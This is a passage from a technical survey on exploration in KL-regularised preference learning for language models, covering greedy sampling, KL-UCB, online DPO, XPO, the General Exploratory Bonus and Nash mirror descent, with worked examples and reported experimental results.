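Under the Bradley-Terry model, the optimum in step 4 is the Gibbs policy. Under the general model it is the Nash policy of a two-player game. Each player chooses a policy, and the first player's payoff is

P(π₁ ≻ π₂) − β KL(π₁‖π_ref) + β KL(π₂‖π_ref),

where P(π₁ ≻ π₂) is the probability that a response from the first policy beats one from the second. The other player tries to make this payoff small. The Nash policy satisfies

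π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(P(y ≻ π | x)/β).

This is a Gibbs policy in which the reward of a response is its probability of beating a response from the same policy. In the earlier example of cyclic preferences over terse, thorough and playful answers, suppose the reference policy gives each answer a third of the time. Each answer then wins half of its comparisons, so the reference policy is already the Nash policy. When both players use the Nash policy, the payoff is 1/2. The regret in a round is how far the learner's policy falls short of 1/2 against its most effective opponent.

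### How a greedy learner still explores

Under either model, the learner only ever plays policies of the form π_ref · exp(f/β)/Z, where f is an estimated reward or win probability between 0 and 1. The multiplier exp(f/β) lies between 1 and exp(1/β). Z is an average of these multipliers under the reference policy, so it lies in the same range. It follows that

exp(−1/β) ≤ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ exp(1/β)

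for every response. A response that the reference policy gives 1% of the time therefore keeps a probability of at least 0.37% when β = 1, however badly the learner has misjudged it. The learner in the opening example had no such floor and gave up on the better response after one failure. The floor drops quickly with β, though. At β = 0.1, the same response might appear only once in 2.2 million draws.

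Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, show most directly how this floor replaces the bonus. They first consider greedy learning from ratings. Any two policies of the above form give a response probabilities that differ by a factor of at most exp(2/β). The learner's squared error on the responses that matter now is therefore at most exp(2/β) times its squared error on the responses of any earlier round. Added up over all t − 1 earlier rounds, the latter is at most a multiple of log(NT), so its average is about log(NT)/t. Summing over rounds gives a regret of at most a constant times

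(1/β) · exp(2/β) · log T · log(NT).

This bound does not depend on the eluder dimension, because every past round provides some information about every response. KL-UCB's analysis needs the eluder dimension to limit how often the learner's predictions can be badly wrong, since the learner might have little information about a response it is about to give.

Wang and colleagues then proved the same bound for Wu and colleagues' algorithm under the Bradley-Terry model. Their bound under the general model has a factor of exp(3/β), which they reduced to exp(1/β) in a version that keeps the eluder dimension. Wu and colleagues had stated both of their bounds as exp(1/β) · d · log(NT) because they were mainly interested in the growth with T. Wang and colleagues traced the factors through the earlier proofs and found exp(2/β) for the Bradley-Terry model and a term with exp(9/β) for the general model.

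### The size of the exponential factor

In the ten-response example, each response has four possible rewards, so there are about a million candidate reward functions. The table compares the bounds on regret from ratings over a million rounds, with all constants set to 1.

| β | exp(2/β) | Greedy sampling | KL-UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 2,800 | 3,300 |
| 0.2 | 22,000 | 42 million | 17,000 |
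| 0.1 | 485 million | 1.9 trillion | 33,000 |

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, each round adds at most 2 to the regret, so the total over a million rounds cannot exceed 2 million. At β = 0.2 and 0.1, the greedy bound is far above this, so it provides no information. Because log T grows slowly, the bound would eventually become informative, but at β = 0.1 that would take more than a trillion rounds.

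In the general analysis by Wang and colleagues, greedy sampling has the smaller bound when exp(2/β) · log T is smaller than the eluder dimension, which happens when the penalty is strong. As the penalty weakens, the exponential factor grows and KL-UCB has the smaller bound. When the penalty weakens further, a second bound for KL-UCB, √(d · T · log(NT)), which does not depend on β, becomes the smaller of its two bounds. In the example, this second bound is about 58,000 and becomes the smaller one when β falls below about 0.06. At that point the penalty no longer helps, and the problem is an ordinary bandit problem.

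These theorems do not show which method is better for flexible models with weak penalties. The eluder dimension d can be very large for flexible models such as neural networks, though it never exceeds the number of rounds, T. A larger d favours greedy sampling in this comparison. With a million rounds and β = 0.2, however, greedy sampling has the smaller bound only if d is above about 304,000, and at that size all the bounds are above 2 million.

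The results also depend on the scale of the rewards. A reward model whose scores span 10 points, combined with β = 1, is equivalent to rewards between 0 and 1 with β = 0.1. Anthropic used β = 0.001 with scores that differed by whole points, so the factor would be at least exp(2,000). The theorems cannot explain why Anthropic's loop worked without an exploration bonus. The proofs assume that the learner reaches the optimum each time, whereas Anthropic stopped well short of it.

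### Is the exponential cost real?

A bound can be much higher than the actual regret, and Wu and colleagues leave open whether greedy sampling needs the exponential factor. A simple case suggests that it cannot avoid the factor entirely. Suppose that β = 0.1 and that all of the reference policy's responses to a prompt have reward 0 except one, which has reward 1 and is sampled about once in 22,000 draws. The optimal policy multiplies the weight of this response by exp(1/β) = exp(10), or about 22,000, so it samples the response about half the time.

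A greedy learner that scores unseen responses at 0 keeps playing the reference policy. With two draws per round, it first sees the good response after about 11,000 rounds on average. It loses 0.069 per round until then, or about 760 in total. If β were 0.05 and the response correspondingly rarer, the wait would be about 240 million rounds.

KL-UCB handles this case better. As ratings come in, the bonus on the ordinary responses shrinks, while the unseen response keeps its full bonus of 1. The policy gives the unseen response a substantial share of draws after a number of rounds that grows roughly as 1/β² instead of exp(1/β). However, the bonus applies to every rare response, including the bad ones. If the reference policy has thousands of rare responses, and a rating of one doesn't help estimate the rewards of the others, KL-UCB has to test each one separately, which means showing the bad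 ones to users.

The published simulations are too small to show how the KL penalty affects the need to explore in language models. Wang and colleagues compared greedy sampling with KL-UCB on a problem with three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions. They ran 5,000 rounds with ten random seeds at each of ten penalty strengths, from β = 2 down to β = 0.0005. Greedy sampling had substantially lower regret under strong and moderate penalties. As the penalty weakened, its policy concentrated on fewer responses and sometimes remained on a bad one, and KL-UCB eventually had lower regret.

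Wu and colleagues ran simulations with comparisons as feedback, six responses and β = 1. The regret curves had similar shapes, but greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than the optimistic methods. This differs from Wang and colleagues' result at the same β. The two tests used different feedback, and the size of the bonus may also matter. Wu and colleagues multiplied the uncertainty by a modest 0.3 or 0.5, and a larger bonus would have caused more exploration. A fair comparison would have to tune the bonus at every β.

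Greedy sampling's clearest advantage is that it takes less computation. KL-UCB's bonus requires a search over pairs of reward functions for each response. An earlier optimistic method for general preferences chose the second response to be as informative as possible about the first. Wu and colleagues found this so difficult to implement that they substituted a tournament, in which the learner draws several responses and picks the best. XPO, the subject of the next section, instead builds optimism into the training loss.

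Both algorithms also assume that the learner can sample exactly from the Gibbs policy. It can do this by rejection sampling, drawing responses from the reference policy and keeping each with probability exp((r̂ − 1)/β). This takes up to exp(1/β) draws on average per accepted response, or about 22,000 at β = 0.1. In practice, developers instead train the model to approximate the Gibbs policy.

### Collecting broad data first

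A year before these greedy results, Zhao and colleagues avoided the exponential factor by assuming that the reference policy covers the possible responses well. Their learner first draws m responses from the reference policy, obtains ratings, fits a reward function and computes the Gibbs policy for it. It then draws n more responses from that policy and refits the reward function on the combined data. The final policy is the Gibbs policy for the refitted reward.

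The first stage must be large enough to bring the error in the estimated reward below about β for every response. The probability of any response then differs between the intermediate and final policies by a factor of at most e⁴, or about 55. This holds for any β, even if both policies have moved far from the reference. The data from the intermediate policy therefore represent the final policy well, and the second stage can be small.

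Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the first stage needs m = D²/β² ratings and the second needs n = 1/(βε) for the final policy to be within ε of the optimum. D² is the coverage coefficient described in the first section. When the rewards of different responses to a prompt are unrelated, it equals one divided by the reference probability of the rarest response. In the three-answer example, D² is 5, so at β = 0.1 the first stage needs about 500 ratings. With ε = 0.01, the second stage needs 1,000, whereas the older analyses, which ignored the benefit of the penalty, would give at least 10,000.

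For the response that appears once in 22,000 draws, however, D² is 22,000, and the first stage needs 2.2 million ratings. In that case the exponential factor is still present, but in the coverage coefficient. KL-UCB's main advance over the two-stage method was that it needs no coverage assumption.

The two-stage method updates the policy only once between rounds of data collection, so it suits paid annotation better than continuous updating. Zhao and colleagues also give a version for comparisons, which multiplies both sample sizes by exp(B), where B is the largest possible reward. This factor is about 2.7 for rewards up to 1 and about 22,000 for rewards up to 10. More samples are needed because the judge almost always prefers a response that is far better than the other, so the outcome provides little information about the size of the difference.

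### What no algorithm can beat

The same 2024 paper gives a lower bound for both ratings and comparisons. For any algorithm, there is some problem on which it needs a number of samples of the order of at least

min(log N/(βε), log N/ε²)

to come within ε of the optimum. The two expressions are equal when ε = β. The penalty therefore reduces the amount of data only when the developer wants a policy whose shortfall is smaller than β. For a cruder target, the ordinary 1/ε² applies.

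*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) has lower bounds on regret for K separate responses without prompts. When β is at least √(K/T), every algorithm has a regret of order at least

(K/β) · log(β²T/K)

on some problem. A learner under a strong penalty therefore cannot do better than log T. When β is smaller than √(K/T), the lower bound is about √(KT), as for ordinary bandits. With ten responses and a million rounds, the boundary lies at β ≈ 0.003.

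KL-UCB matches these lower bounds up to logarithmic factors, so its dependence on 1/β is close to the best possible. The greedy bounds have an exponentially worse dependence. The lower bounds limit the best worst-case performance that any algorithm can achieve, so they don't determine how badly greedy sampling can do.

### When no candidate reward is right

All the upper bounds so far assume that the true reward or preference function is on the learner's list. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, drop this assumption for ratings. They write ζ for the largest error that the best candidate makes on any prompt and response. Their variant of KL-UCB adds ζ to every bonus, so that the inflated reward still exceeds the true one, and limits the result to values between 0 and 1. Its regret is at most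 a constant times

(1/β) · (d · log(NT) + T · ζ²).

The second term grows in proportion to T, because more data cannot correct a model that cannot represent the truth. In the ten-response example with β = 0.2 and ζ = 0.1, it adds 0.05 per round, or 50,000 over a million rounds, compared with only 17,000 for the learning term. The penalty helps here too, because this term depends on the square of the error, but only if ζ is smaller than β. Otherwise, ζ²/β is at least as large as ζ.

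Even if the best available reward model is accurate almost everywhere, giving a score of 1 to one kind of worthless response makes ζ = 1 and the bound vacuous. The previous section described this kind of error as the main cause of overoptimisation. The basic algorithm also needs to know ζ in advance. Hong and colleagues suggest running it with several guesses and choosing among them, which adds to the regret. They leave comparison feedback and heavy-tailed errors, where very large mistakes are not especially rare, to future work. They also note research suggesting that a KL penalty may offer little protection against heavy-tailed errors.

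### What penalised regret leaves out

The log T results are for regret on the penalised objective, which compares the learner with the Gibbs policy rather than with the best response to each prompt. In the three-answer example at β = 0.5, the Gibbs policy earns an average reward of 0.675, while always giving answer C would earn 1. A learner that had found the Gibbs policy would have no further regret, but over a million rounds it would earn 325,000 less reward than if it always gave answer C.

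A developer who cares only about reward can lower β, but this makes learning slower. The Gibbs policy scores at least as well on the penalised objective as a policy that always gives the best response. That policy pays a penalty of β · log(1/p), where p is the reference probability of the best response. Over T rounds, the total shortfall in reward with KL-UCB is therefore at most about

T · β · log(1/p) + (1/β) · d · log(NT).

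As β decreases, the first term falls and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when β is proportional to 1/√T, and both terms then grow as √T, up to logarithms. The penalty therefore replaces the ordinary bandit problem with one whose target is a smoother mixture of responses, without making the original problem easier. Developers benefit to the extent that they want this mixture itself, for instance because they do not fully trust the reward.

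The regret for greedy sampling also excludes the reference policy's response in each round. If regret averaged the shortfalls of both responses, greedy sampling would add at least 0.08 to its regret per round in the three-answer example at β = 0.5, even after it had learned everything. Its regret would grow in proportion to T.

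## Exploration bonuses in online direct preference optimisation

KL-UCB and greedy sampling both fit a reward function to the feedback and then adopt the Gibbs policy for it. For a language model, each refit means training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) combines these two steps by training the policy directly on the comparisons. Researchers first used DPO on fixed datasets and soon moved it online, where, like greedy sampling, it collects few comparisons for responses that the policy rarely produces. XPO and the General Exploratory Bonus each add a term to the DPO loss to make the policy try such responses.

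### The reward inside the policy

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the formula for the Gibbs policy and solved it for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log(π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it for a language model. But it is the same for any two responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. What remains is the implicit reward of a policy,

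r̂(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

DPO adjusts the policy to minimise the sum over all comparisons of

−log σ(r̂(winner) − r̂(loser)).

This is the usual loss for training a reward model, with the implicit reward in place of a separate network's score. In the three-answer example from the first section, the Gibbs policy at β = 0.5 lowers answer A from 0.50 to 0.18 and raises answer C from 0.20 to 0.53. Their implicit rewards are −0.51 and 0.49, which differ by 1, the true difference in reward. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, any reward function equals the implicit reward of some policy, up to a constant for each prompt, so the substitution loses no generality.

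Each training step raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a weight of β · σ(r̂(loser) − r̂(winner)). The weight is β/2 at the start, when the policy equals the reference. It approaches β for pairs the policy ranks badly wrong and zero for pairs it ranks correctly by a wide margin. Without this weighting, the model could degenerate. DPO, which includes it, did at least as well as PPO at summarisation and single-turn dialogue on models of up to 6 billion parameters. In Google DeepMind's much larger online experiment, covered later, methods without a reward model did worse.

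### Moving DPO online

The original DPO method generates no responses during training. Xiong and colleagues made it iterative: the current model writes pairs of responses, a judge labels them, DPO updates the model, and the new model writes the next pairs. Based on their analysis, they recommend drawing the two responses in a pair from different policies, one close to the current estimate of the optimum and the other chosen to add variety. They point to a project from the same period that did something similar by comparing the best of four responses with the worst of four, as ranked by a preference model of only 0.4 billion parameters.

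Online AI feedback, the AI-judged method of Guo and colleagues, runs this loop at every training step. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) notes that the loop also works with other losses, including a squared loss. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had the AI judge give scores instead of choices, and the scores agreed with people's judgements more often. They fine-tuned the policy on its own responses, weighted according to the scores, and report better results than with online AI feedback.

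### A good response that never appears

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses. The common one has a reward of 0.5 and a probability of 0.9999 under the reference policy. The rare one has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.0001. The rare response takes 10,000 draws to appear on average, or about 5,000 rounds with two draws each. There is still a 37% chance that it has not appeared after 5,000 rounds, and a 14% chance after 10,000 rounds.

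Until the rare response appears, every comparison is between the common response and itself. The two implicit rewards cancel and the loss is log 2 whatever the policy, so DPO has no gradient to move the policy away from the reference. In a real model, comparisons between other responses also change the rare response's probability, because all responses depend on the same weights. These changes may raise or lower it, since they are not based on any judgement of the rare response. Even when the rare response appears, it loses its first comparison with the common response 38% of the time.

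*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) uses a problem of this form to prove that online DPO can be exponentially slow. The better response has a reference probability of exp(−1/(8β)), which is 0.0001 when β is about 0.0136. With a probability of about 37%, online DPO then uses the reference policy for the first ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds, or 5,000 in the example. At this β, the optimal policy gives the better response nearly every time, and the reference policy scores 0.375 lower per round on the penalised objective.

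The previous section gave a similar example for greedy sampling. The theorem proves that online DPO can need exponentially many samples, at least on a constructed problem with only two candidate policies. It also shows a limit to the benefit of online sampling that Tang and colleagues measured, because fresh samples do not help a policy find behaviour that it almost never produces.

### How XPO adds optimism

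XPO, short for Exploratory Preference Optimization, makes two changes to online DPO. In each round it draws one response from the current policy and the other, ỹ, from the reference policy. It then chooses the next policy by minimising

DPO loss + κ · Σ log π(ỹ),

where the sum runs over all the reference responses so far and κ is a small positive weight. The second term lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy gives. Since probabilities must sum to 1, other responses gain.

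This is a form of optimism because of what a policy implies about the best attainable result. As the first section showed, β log Z(x) is the maximum of the penalised objective for a prompt. The formula that Rafailov and colleagues inverted can also be written as

β log Z(x) = r(x,ỹ) − β log(π_opt(ỹ|x)/π_ref(ỹ|x)).

If a candidate policy π were optimal, substituting it for π_opt would give the maximum. The reward and the reference probability of ỹ are the same for every candidate, so a lower log π(ỹ) implies a higher maximum. Among policies that fit the comparisons equally well, XPO therefore selects the one with the highest implied maximum. Unlike KL-UCB, it does not have to search for a separate bonus for each response.

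In the two-response example, suppose the candidates are the reference policy and the optimal policy. After one comparison of the common response with itself, both policies have the same DPO loss. The log-probability of the common response is about −0.0001 under the reference policy and −27.6 under the optimal one, so XPO switches to the optimal policy and shows the rare response in the next round.

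The bonus must also be small enough for new comparisons to outweigh it. If the rare response actually had a reward of 0, each further comparison would raise the mistaken policy's DPO loss by an average of 0.09 relative to the reference policy's, while the bonus would subtract 27.6κ. XPO would return to the reference policy only if κ were below about 0.0033. In the theorem, Xie and colleagues set κ in proportion to β and reduce it as 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds.

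### What the XPO theorem guarantees

With high probability, the best policy that XPO finds in T rounds falls short of the optimum by at most about

(V + R) · e^(2R) · √(C · log(NT)/T),

leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors. N is the number of candidate policies and R is the largest possible reward. V limits how far any candidate can depart from the reference: the ratio of their probabilities for a response must lie between exp(−V/β) and exp(V/β).

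C, the coverability of the candidate policies, measures how well a single distribution over responses can represent them all. For each distribution, there is a largest factor by which any candidate's probability for any response exceeds the distribution's, and C is the smallest value this factor can take. In the example, a distribution that gives each response half the time shows that C is at most 2. With the reference policy as the distribution, the factor would be nearly 10,000. Older guarantees depended on the reference policy's factor, which can grow exponentially as β falls. XPO's guarantee depends on C, so it holds even when the reference policy hardly ever gives the best response.

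The theorem assumes that the judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the optimal policy is among the candidates, and that the learner finds the exact minimum of the loss in every round. The last assumption is the most doubtful for a neural network. The added term makes the loss harder to minimise, even for simple policies. Xie and colleagues expect this difficulty to grow as β approaches zero, which is also where exploration matters most. C may also be huge, because in general it is limited only by the number of possible responses. It is small when the candidate policies concentrate on mostly the same responses.

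The proof bounds the average shortfall over all rounds by a similar expression, so XPO's regret grows roughly as √T. KL-UCB's later log T bound is better for a fixed β, though it applies to ratings. Xie and colleagues thought a sharper bound should be possible for strong penalties.

### The XPO experiment

Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds with XPO and, for comparison, with iterative DPO. Both runs used β = 0.1 and a preference model of the same size to judge the answers. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers and the score corrects for length, XPO scored 29.4 and iterative DPO 27.3. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts, XPO scored 27.2 and iterative DPO 24.9. XPO was also 3 points better on grade-school mathematics, where iterative DPO had got worse during training.

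Gains of about 2 points on the chat benchmarks are within the noise. Xie and colleagues warn that runs with different random seeds can differ by 3 to 4 points, and they did not repeat the runs. A simpler way of getting varied responses also did well. A model from Dong and colleagues' *RLHF Workflow*, trained on the best and worst of eight responses per prompt, scored 31.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and 23.1 on Arena-Hard, but it needed four times as many generated responses.

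The experiment also departed from the algorithm in the theorem. It drew both responses from the current policy and set κ to 0.00001 in the first round, 0.000005 in the second and zero in the third. According to Xie and colleagues' own analysis, drawing both responses from the current policy can prevent exploration when β is small. The result is therefore weak evidence for the theory, however one interprets the 2 points.

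### An objection to the earlier bonuses

Two other methods, SELM and VPO, appeared at almost the same time as XPO. Their derivations begin with a separate reward model and add a bonus that grows with the maximum of the penalised objective under that model. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that this kind of bonus fails to produce optimism and instead favours responses that the reference policy already gives often.

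For the ordinary KL penalty, their proof starts from the bonus κ · β log Z(x), where Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy. DPO replaces the reward r with β log(π/π_ref), so exp(r/β) becomes π/π_ref. The average of this ratio under the reference policy is the sum of π over all responses, which is 1. Log Z(x) is therefore zero, so the bonus is zero for every policy and cannot change what the learner does.

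The bonus therefore has no effect under the ordinary KL penalty, but it pulls the policy towards the reference under some other penalties. If the penalty is the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference to the policy, the bonus becomes the average of log(π/π_ref) under the reference policy. This average equals −KL(π_ref‖π), which is largest when the two policies are identical. The Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities, also produces this pull.

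The objection applies more to the derivations than to the implemented methods. SELM's implementation measures rewards relative to a reference response, which leaves the same log π(ỹ) term as in XPO. XPO derives that term differently, and Li and colleagues object that its derivation works only for the KL penalty. They accept that the terms in all three implementations encourage exploration.

### The General Exploratory Bonus

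Li and colleagues call a bonus optimistic if it raises a response's probability less strongly the more often earlier policies gave that response, with the reference policy standing in for the earlier ones. Their General Exploratory Bonus (GEB) meets this condition because it depends on the reference policy in a way that offsets the penalty's pull. Under the ordinary KL penalty, GEB adds κ times the average of u(π(y|x)) over the reference policy's responses to the objective the learner maximises, where u is any suitable decreasing function. Choosing u = 1 − log π gives XPO's term. Li and colleagues tested three other choices which, leaving out constants, are −π, 1/π and arctanh(1 − π).

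This definition treats rarity under the reference policy as a sign of uncertainty. KL-UCB's bonus shrinks as ratings accumulate, but in GEB a response that is rare under the reference policy keeps its advantage after many comparisons, unless the developers update the reference policy between rounds. The −π version could also have little effect unless the implementation uses something like an average per token. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.7, has a total probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, so a change in the model's weights hardly alters −π.

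### How much GEB gained

Li and colleagues trained a Mistral model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A reward model supplied the labels. The table gives each method's win rate in per cent against its starting model on held-out prompts, under the ordinary KL penalty.

| Method | Mistral, main run | Mistral, mean of five | Llama, main run | Llama, mean of five |
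|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 78.4 | 77.5 | 73.1 | 72.9 |
| SELM | 77.6 | – | 74.2 | – |
| XPO | 79.7 | – | 72.4 | – |
| VPO | 78.6 | – | 71.6 | – |
| GEB, −π | 81.0 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 73.9 |
| GEB, 1/π | 80.0 | 79.7 | 74.8 | 74.4 |
| GEB, arctanh(1 − π) | 79.7 | 79.6 | 75.0 | 74.6 |

In the main runs, GEB gained between 1.2 and 2.6 points over iterative DPO. These gains may be overstated, because Li and colleagues tried bonus weights at several scales and reported the best, while iterative DPO has no bonus weight to tune. The repeated runs are better evidence, with gains of 2.1 to 3.1 points for Mistral and 1.0 to 1.7 for Llama. Five of the six differences have p-values below 0.05. A small improvement over plain iterative DPO is therefore plausible. GEB's advantage over XPO, SELM and VPO is less certain, since the repeated runs did not include them.

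The gains may also have come from something other than exploration. Li and colleagues applied the bonus only to rejected responses, to avoid lowering the probability of preferred ones, and this worked better than applying it to all responses. But DPO already lowers the probability of rejected responses, so the bonus may help partly by lowering it further. The final policies did sample responses with lower probabilities under the reference policy, but their wording was barely more varied. Distinct four-word sequences made up 84.2% of the total under DPO and between 84.2% and 84.5% under GEB.

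The effect was larger in an experiment designed to need exploration. Li and colleagues took 17,000 mathematics problems and removed about 5,000 that the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, could solve within two attempts. They trained on the rest, pairing a correct answer with a wrong one. On OlympiadBench, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts rose from 57.8% with DPO to between 64.6% and 65.8% with GEB. On the 2025 AIME, a 30-problem competition for American high-school students, it rose from 23.2% to between 28.2% and 29.5%, a gain of only one or two problems.

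### Who supplied the labels

People did not label any responses in the XPO or GEB experiments. This matters more for exploration than for ordinary training, because a bonus for rare responses moves the policy towards text unlike the judge's training data, and the judge is most likely to overrate such text. A win rate based on a similar judge would count the overrated answers as successes. GPT-4 provided a more independent check of the GEB models on AlpacaEval 2, with mixed results: on Llama, iterative DPO scored 25.7 and the three versions of GEB scored 28.3, 26.1 and 24.9. In the mathematics experiment, a verifier checked whether answers were correct, so the policy had much less to gain from answers that a judge would overrate.

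## Nash mirror descent with known preferences

The DPO methods in the previous section assume that every response has a hidden reward. This assumption fails when preferences form a cycle. Suppose a prompt has three responses, and judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 90% of the time. A consistent ranking agrees with at most two of these preferences, so if every judge had one, the three rates could not all exceed two-thirds. Some judges must therefore be inconsistent, perhaps because they weigh accuracy in one comparison and tone in another.

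A reward model trained on such judgements still gives each response a score. Suppose the reference policy gives A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and developers collect comparisons between pairs of its responses. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward is highest for C, slightly lower for A and much lower for B. Munos and colleagues proved that such rewards always reproduce each response's average win rate against the policy that generated the data, and C has the highest average, 62%. But the same rewards imply that C beats B in 81% of comparisons, when B actually wins 90%. The error is this large because only 6% of the pairs compare B with C.

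A policy trained on these rewards moves towards C and then loses to B. If the developers retrain the reward model on the new responses, as Anthropic did every week, the retrained model ranks B above C, and a later one ranks A above B. With a weak penalty, retraining can keep the policy cycling through C, B and A indefinitely.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, when there are no exact ties, a reward function can agree with the majority on every pair if and only if the majority's preferences contain no cycle.

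### The penalised preference game

In December 2023, Munos and colleagues proposed looking for a policy that no other policy beats. Below, P_β(π₁ ≻ π₂) denotes the first player's penalised payoff in their game, as given in the section on KL penalties. The Nash policy has a payoff of at least 1/2 against every opponent.

There is exactly one such policy for each β above zero. Suppose that u and v were both Nash policies. By the formula given earlier, each equals the reference policy reweighted by exp(win rate against itself/β), so for every response, β log(u/v) is the win rate against u minus the win rate against v, up to a constant. Average this equation over responses from u, and subtract its average over responses from v. The left side becomes β KL(u‖v) + β KL(v‖u), and the right side becomes

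P(u ≻ u) − P(u ≻ v) − P(v ≻ u) + P(v ≻ v) = 1/2 − 1 + 1/2 = 0.

Neither KL divergence can be negative, so both are zero and u equals v. Economists call this solution a quantal response equilibrium, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes. In such an equilibrium, players choose better options more often than worse ones, but they don't always choose the best one.

At β = 0.1, the Nash policy in the example gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.46, 0.21 and 0.33. Its guarantee applies to the penalised payoff, so another policy can still win most comparisons against it. A policy that always answers C beats the Nash policy 60% of the time, but its penalty for distance from the reference is 0.23, compared with 0.02 for the Nash policy, so its payoff is only 0.39.

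The guarantee is also relative to the judges' preferences and the other available responses. If every available response to a medical question is dangerous, the Nash policy will still give one of them.

### Mirror descent

The formula for the Nash policy has the policy on both sides, so an algorithm has to approach the policy in steps. Repeatedly playing the best response to the previous policy fails badly in the example at β = 0.1. The best response to the reference gives A 78% of the time. The best response to that policy gives C 86% of the time, the next gives B 97%, and the next gives A 99%.

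Mirror descent limits how far the policy moves in one step. Given an estimated gain g(y) from each response, the new policy maximises

α E[g(y)] − KL(π‖π_t),

where π_t is the current policy, the expectation is over responses from π, and α is the step size. This is the penalised objective from the first section, scaled by α, with the current policy in place of the reference and 1/α in place of β. The same derivation therefore gives

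π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(α g(y)).

Ordinary gradient ascent has the same structure but measures distance by squared differences, so it treats a rise from 0.1% to 1.1% like a rise from 50% to 51%. It can also push a probability below zero. The KL divergence depends on relative changes, which makes the update multiplicative and keeps every probability positive. This multiplicative update is also called Hedge, the name *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) uses when it applies the preference game to image generators.

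One step from the reference policy gives a Gibbs policy with the gain as the reward. Each further step multiplies the policy by another factor that depends on the gain, so without a correction the policy would keep moving away from the reference. Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, corrects for this by mixing some of the reference policy into the current policy before each step.

### One step of Nash-MD

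The algorithm assumes that it can look up the probability that any response beats any other. Each step has three parts:

1. Mix the current policy with the reference policy: π_mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−αβ) · π_ref(y)^(αβ).
2. Calculate each response's win rate against this mixture, P(y ≻ π_mix).
3. Reweight the mixture by the win rates: π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_mix(y) · exp(α P(y ≻ π_mix)).

The mixture is geometric, which means that it averages the logarithms of the probabilities. A larger β gives the reference more weight.

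In the example, the algorithm starts at the reference policy, so the first mixture is also the reference policy. A wins 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.58 of its comparisons against this policy, counting a comparison with itself as half a win. With α = 1, the whole step is as follows.

| | Mixture | Win rate | exp(win rate) | Product | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.58 | 1.79 | 1.07 | 0.64 |
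| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.35 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.62 | 1.86 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

C has the highest win rate because it beats A, the most common response, and C's probability grows by 12%. A's probability grows by 7% because A still often faces B, which it beats. The second step, with β = 0.1, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.20 and 0.13. C continues to grow, and eventually A's probability falls as C's rises. B recovers once C is common enough for B to beat it often.

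If α stays at 1, the policy spirals in towards probabilities of 0.45, 0.19 and 0.35, which are close to the Nash policy's but not equal to them. They differ because the algorithm measures win rates against the mixture, while the Nash policy is a best response to itself.

### The convergence theorem

Munos and colleagues proved that each step satisfies

KL(π_Nash‖π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − αβ) KL(π_Nash‖π_t) + 2α².

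The first term is a contraction, which removes a fraction αβ of the remaining distance to the Nash policy. The second term is an error from treating the win rates as fixed during the step.

The contraction comes from the mixing. Moving towards the reference shrinks the distance to the Nash policy by the factor 1 − αβ, apart from a correction for how far the mixture and the Nash policy each lie from the reference. The reweighting then changes the distance by at most α times the difference between 1/2, the mixture's win rate against itself, and the Nash policy's win rate against the mixture, plus the error of 2α². Together, the correction and the difference equal

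α · (1/2 − P_β(π_Nash ≻ π_mix)),

which cannot be positive, because the Nash policy has a payoff of at least 1/2 against every opponent. The terms combine in this way only because the opponent is the mixture.

With a constant step size, the two parts of the bound balance at a distance of 2α/β. Smaller steps reduce the error but also slow the contraction, so the theorem starts with large steps and shrinks them. With α = 2/(β(t+2)) in step t, counting from zero, the distance after T steps is at most

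8/(β²(T+1)).

The first step then has α = 1/β, so it produces the best response to the reference policy, which is an exact Gibbs policy. Later steps correct the first step's overshoot.

At β = 0.1, the theorem needs about 80,000 steps to guarantee a KL divergence of 0.01, which is very pessimistic for the example. With a constant α of 1, the bound allows a final distance of 20, whereas the actual distance is about 0.002. The bound's advantage is that it does not depend on the number of possible responses.

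### Serving the latest policy

The theorem applies to the last policy the algorithm produces. Many older methods for solving games, such as fictitious play, guarantee only that the average of all their policies converges. In fictitious play, each player repeatedly plays the best response to the average of the opponent's past policies. To serve such an average, a developer would have to keep every past model and pick one at random for each request. A model with 70 billion parameters takes about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so 10,000 versions would fill 1.4 petabytes. Averaging the models' weights saves space but does not generally produce the average policy.

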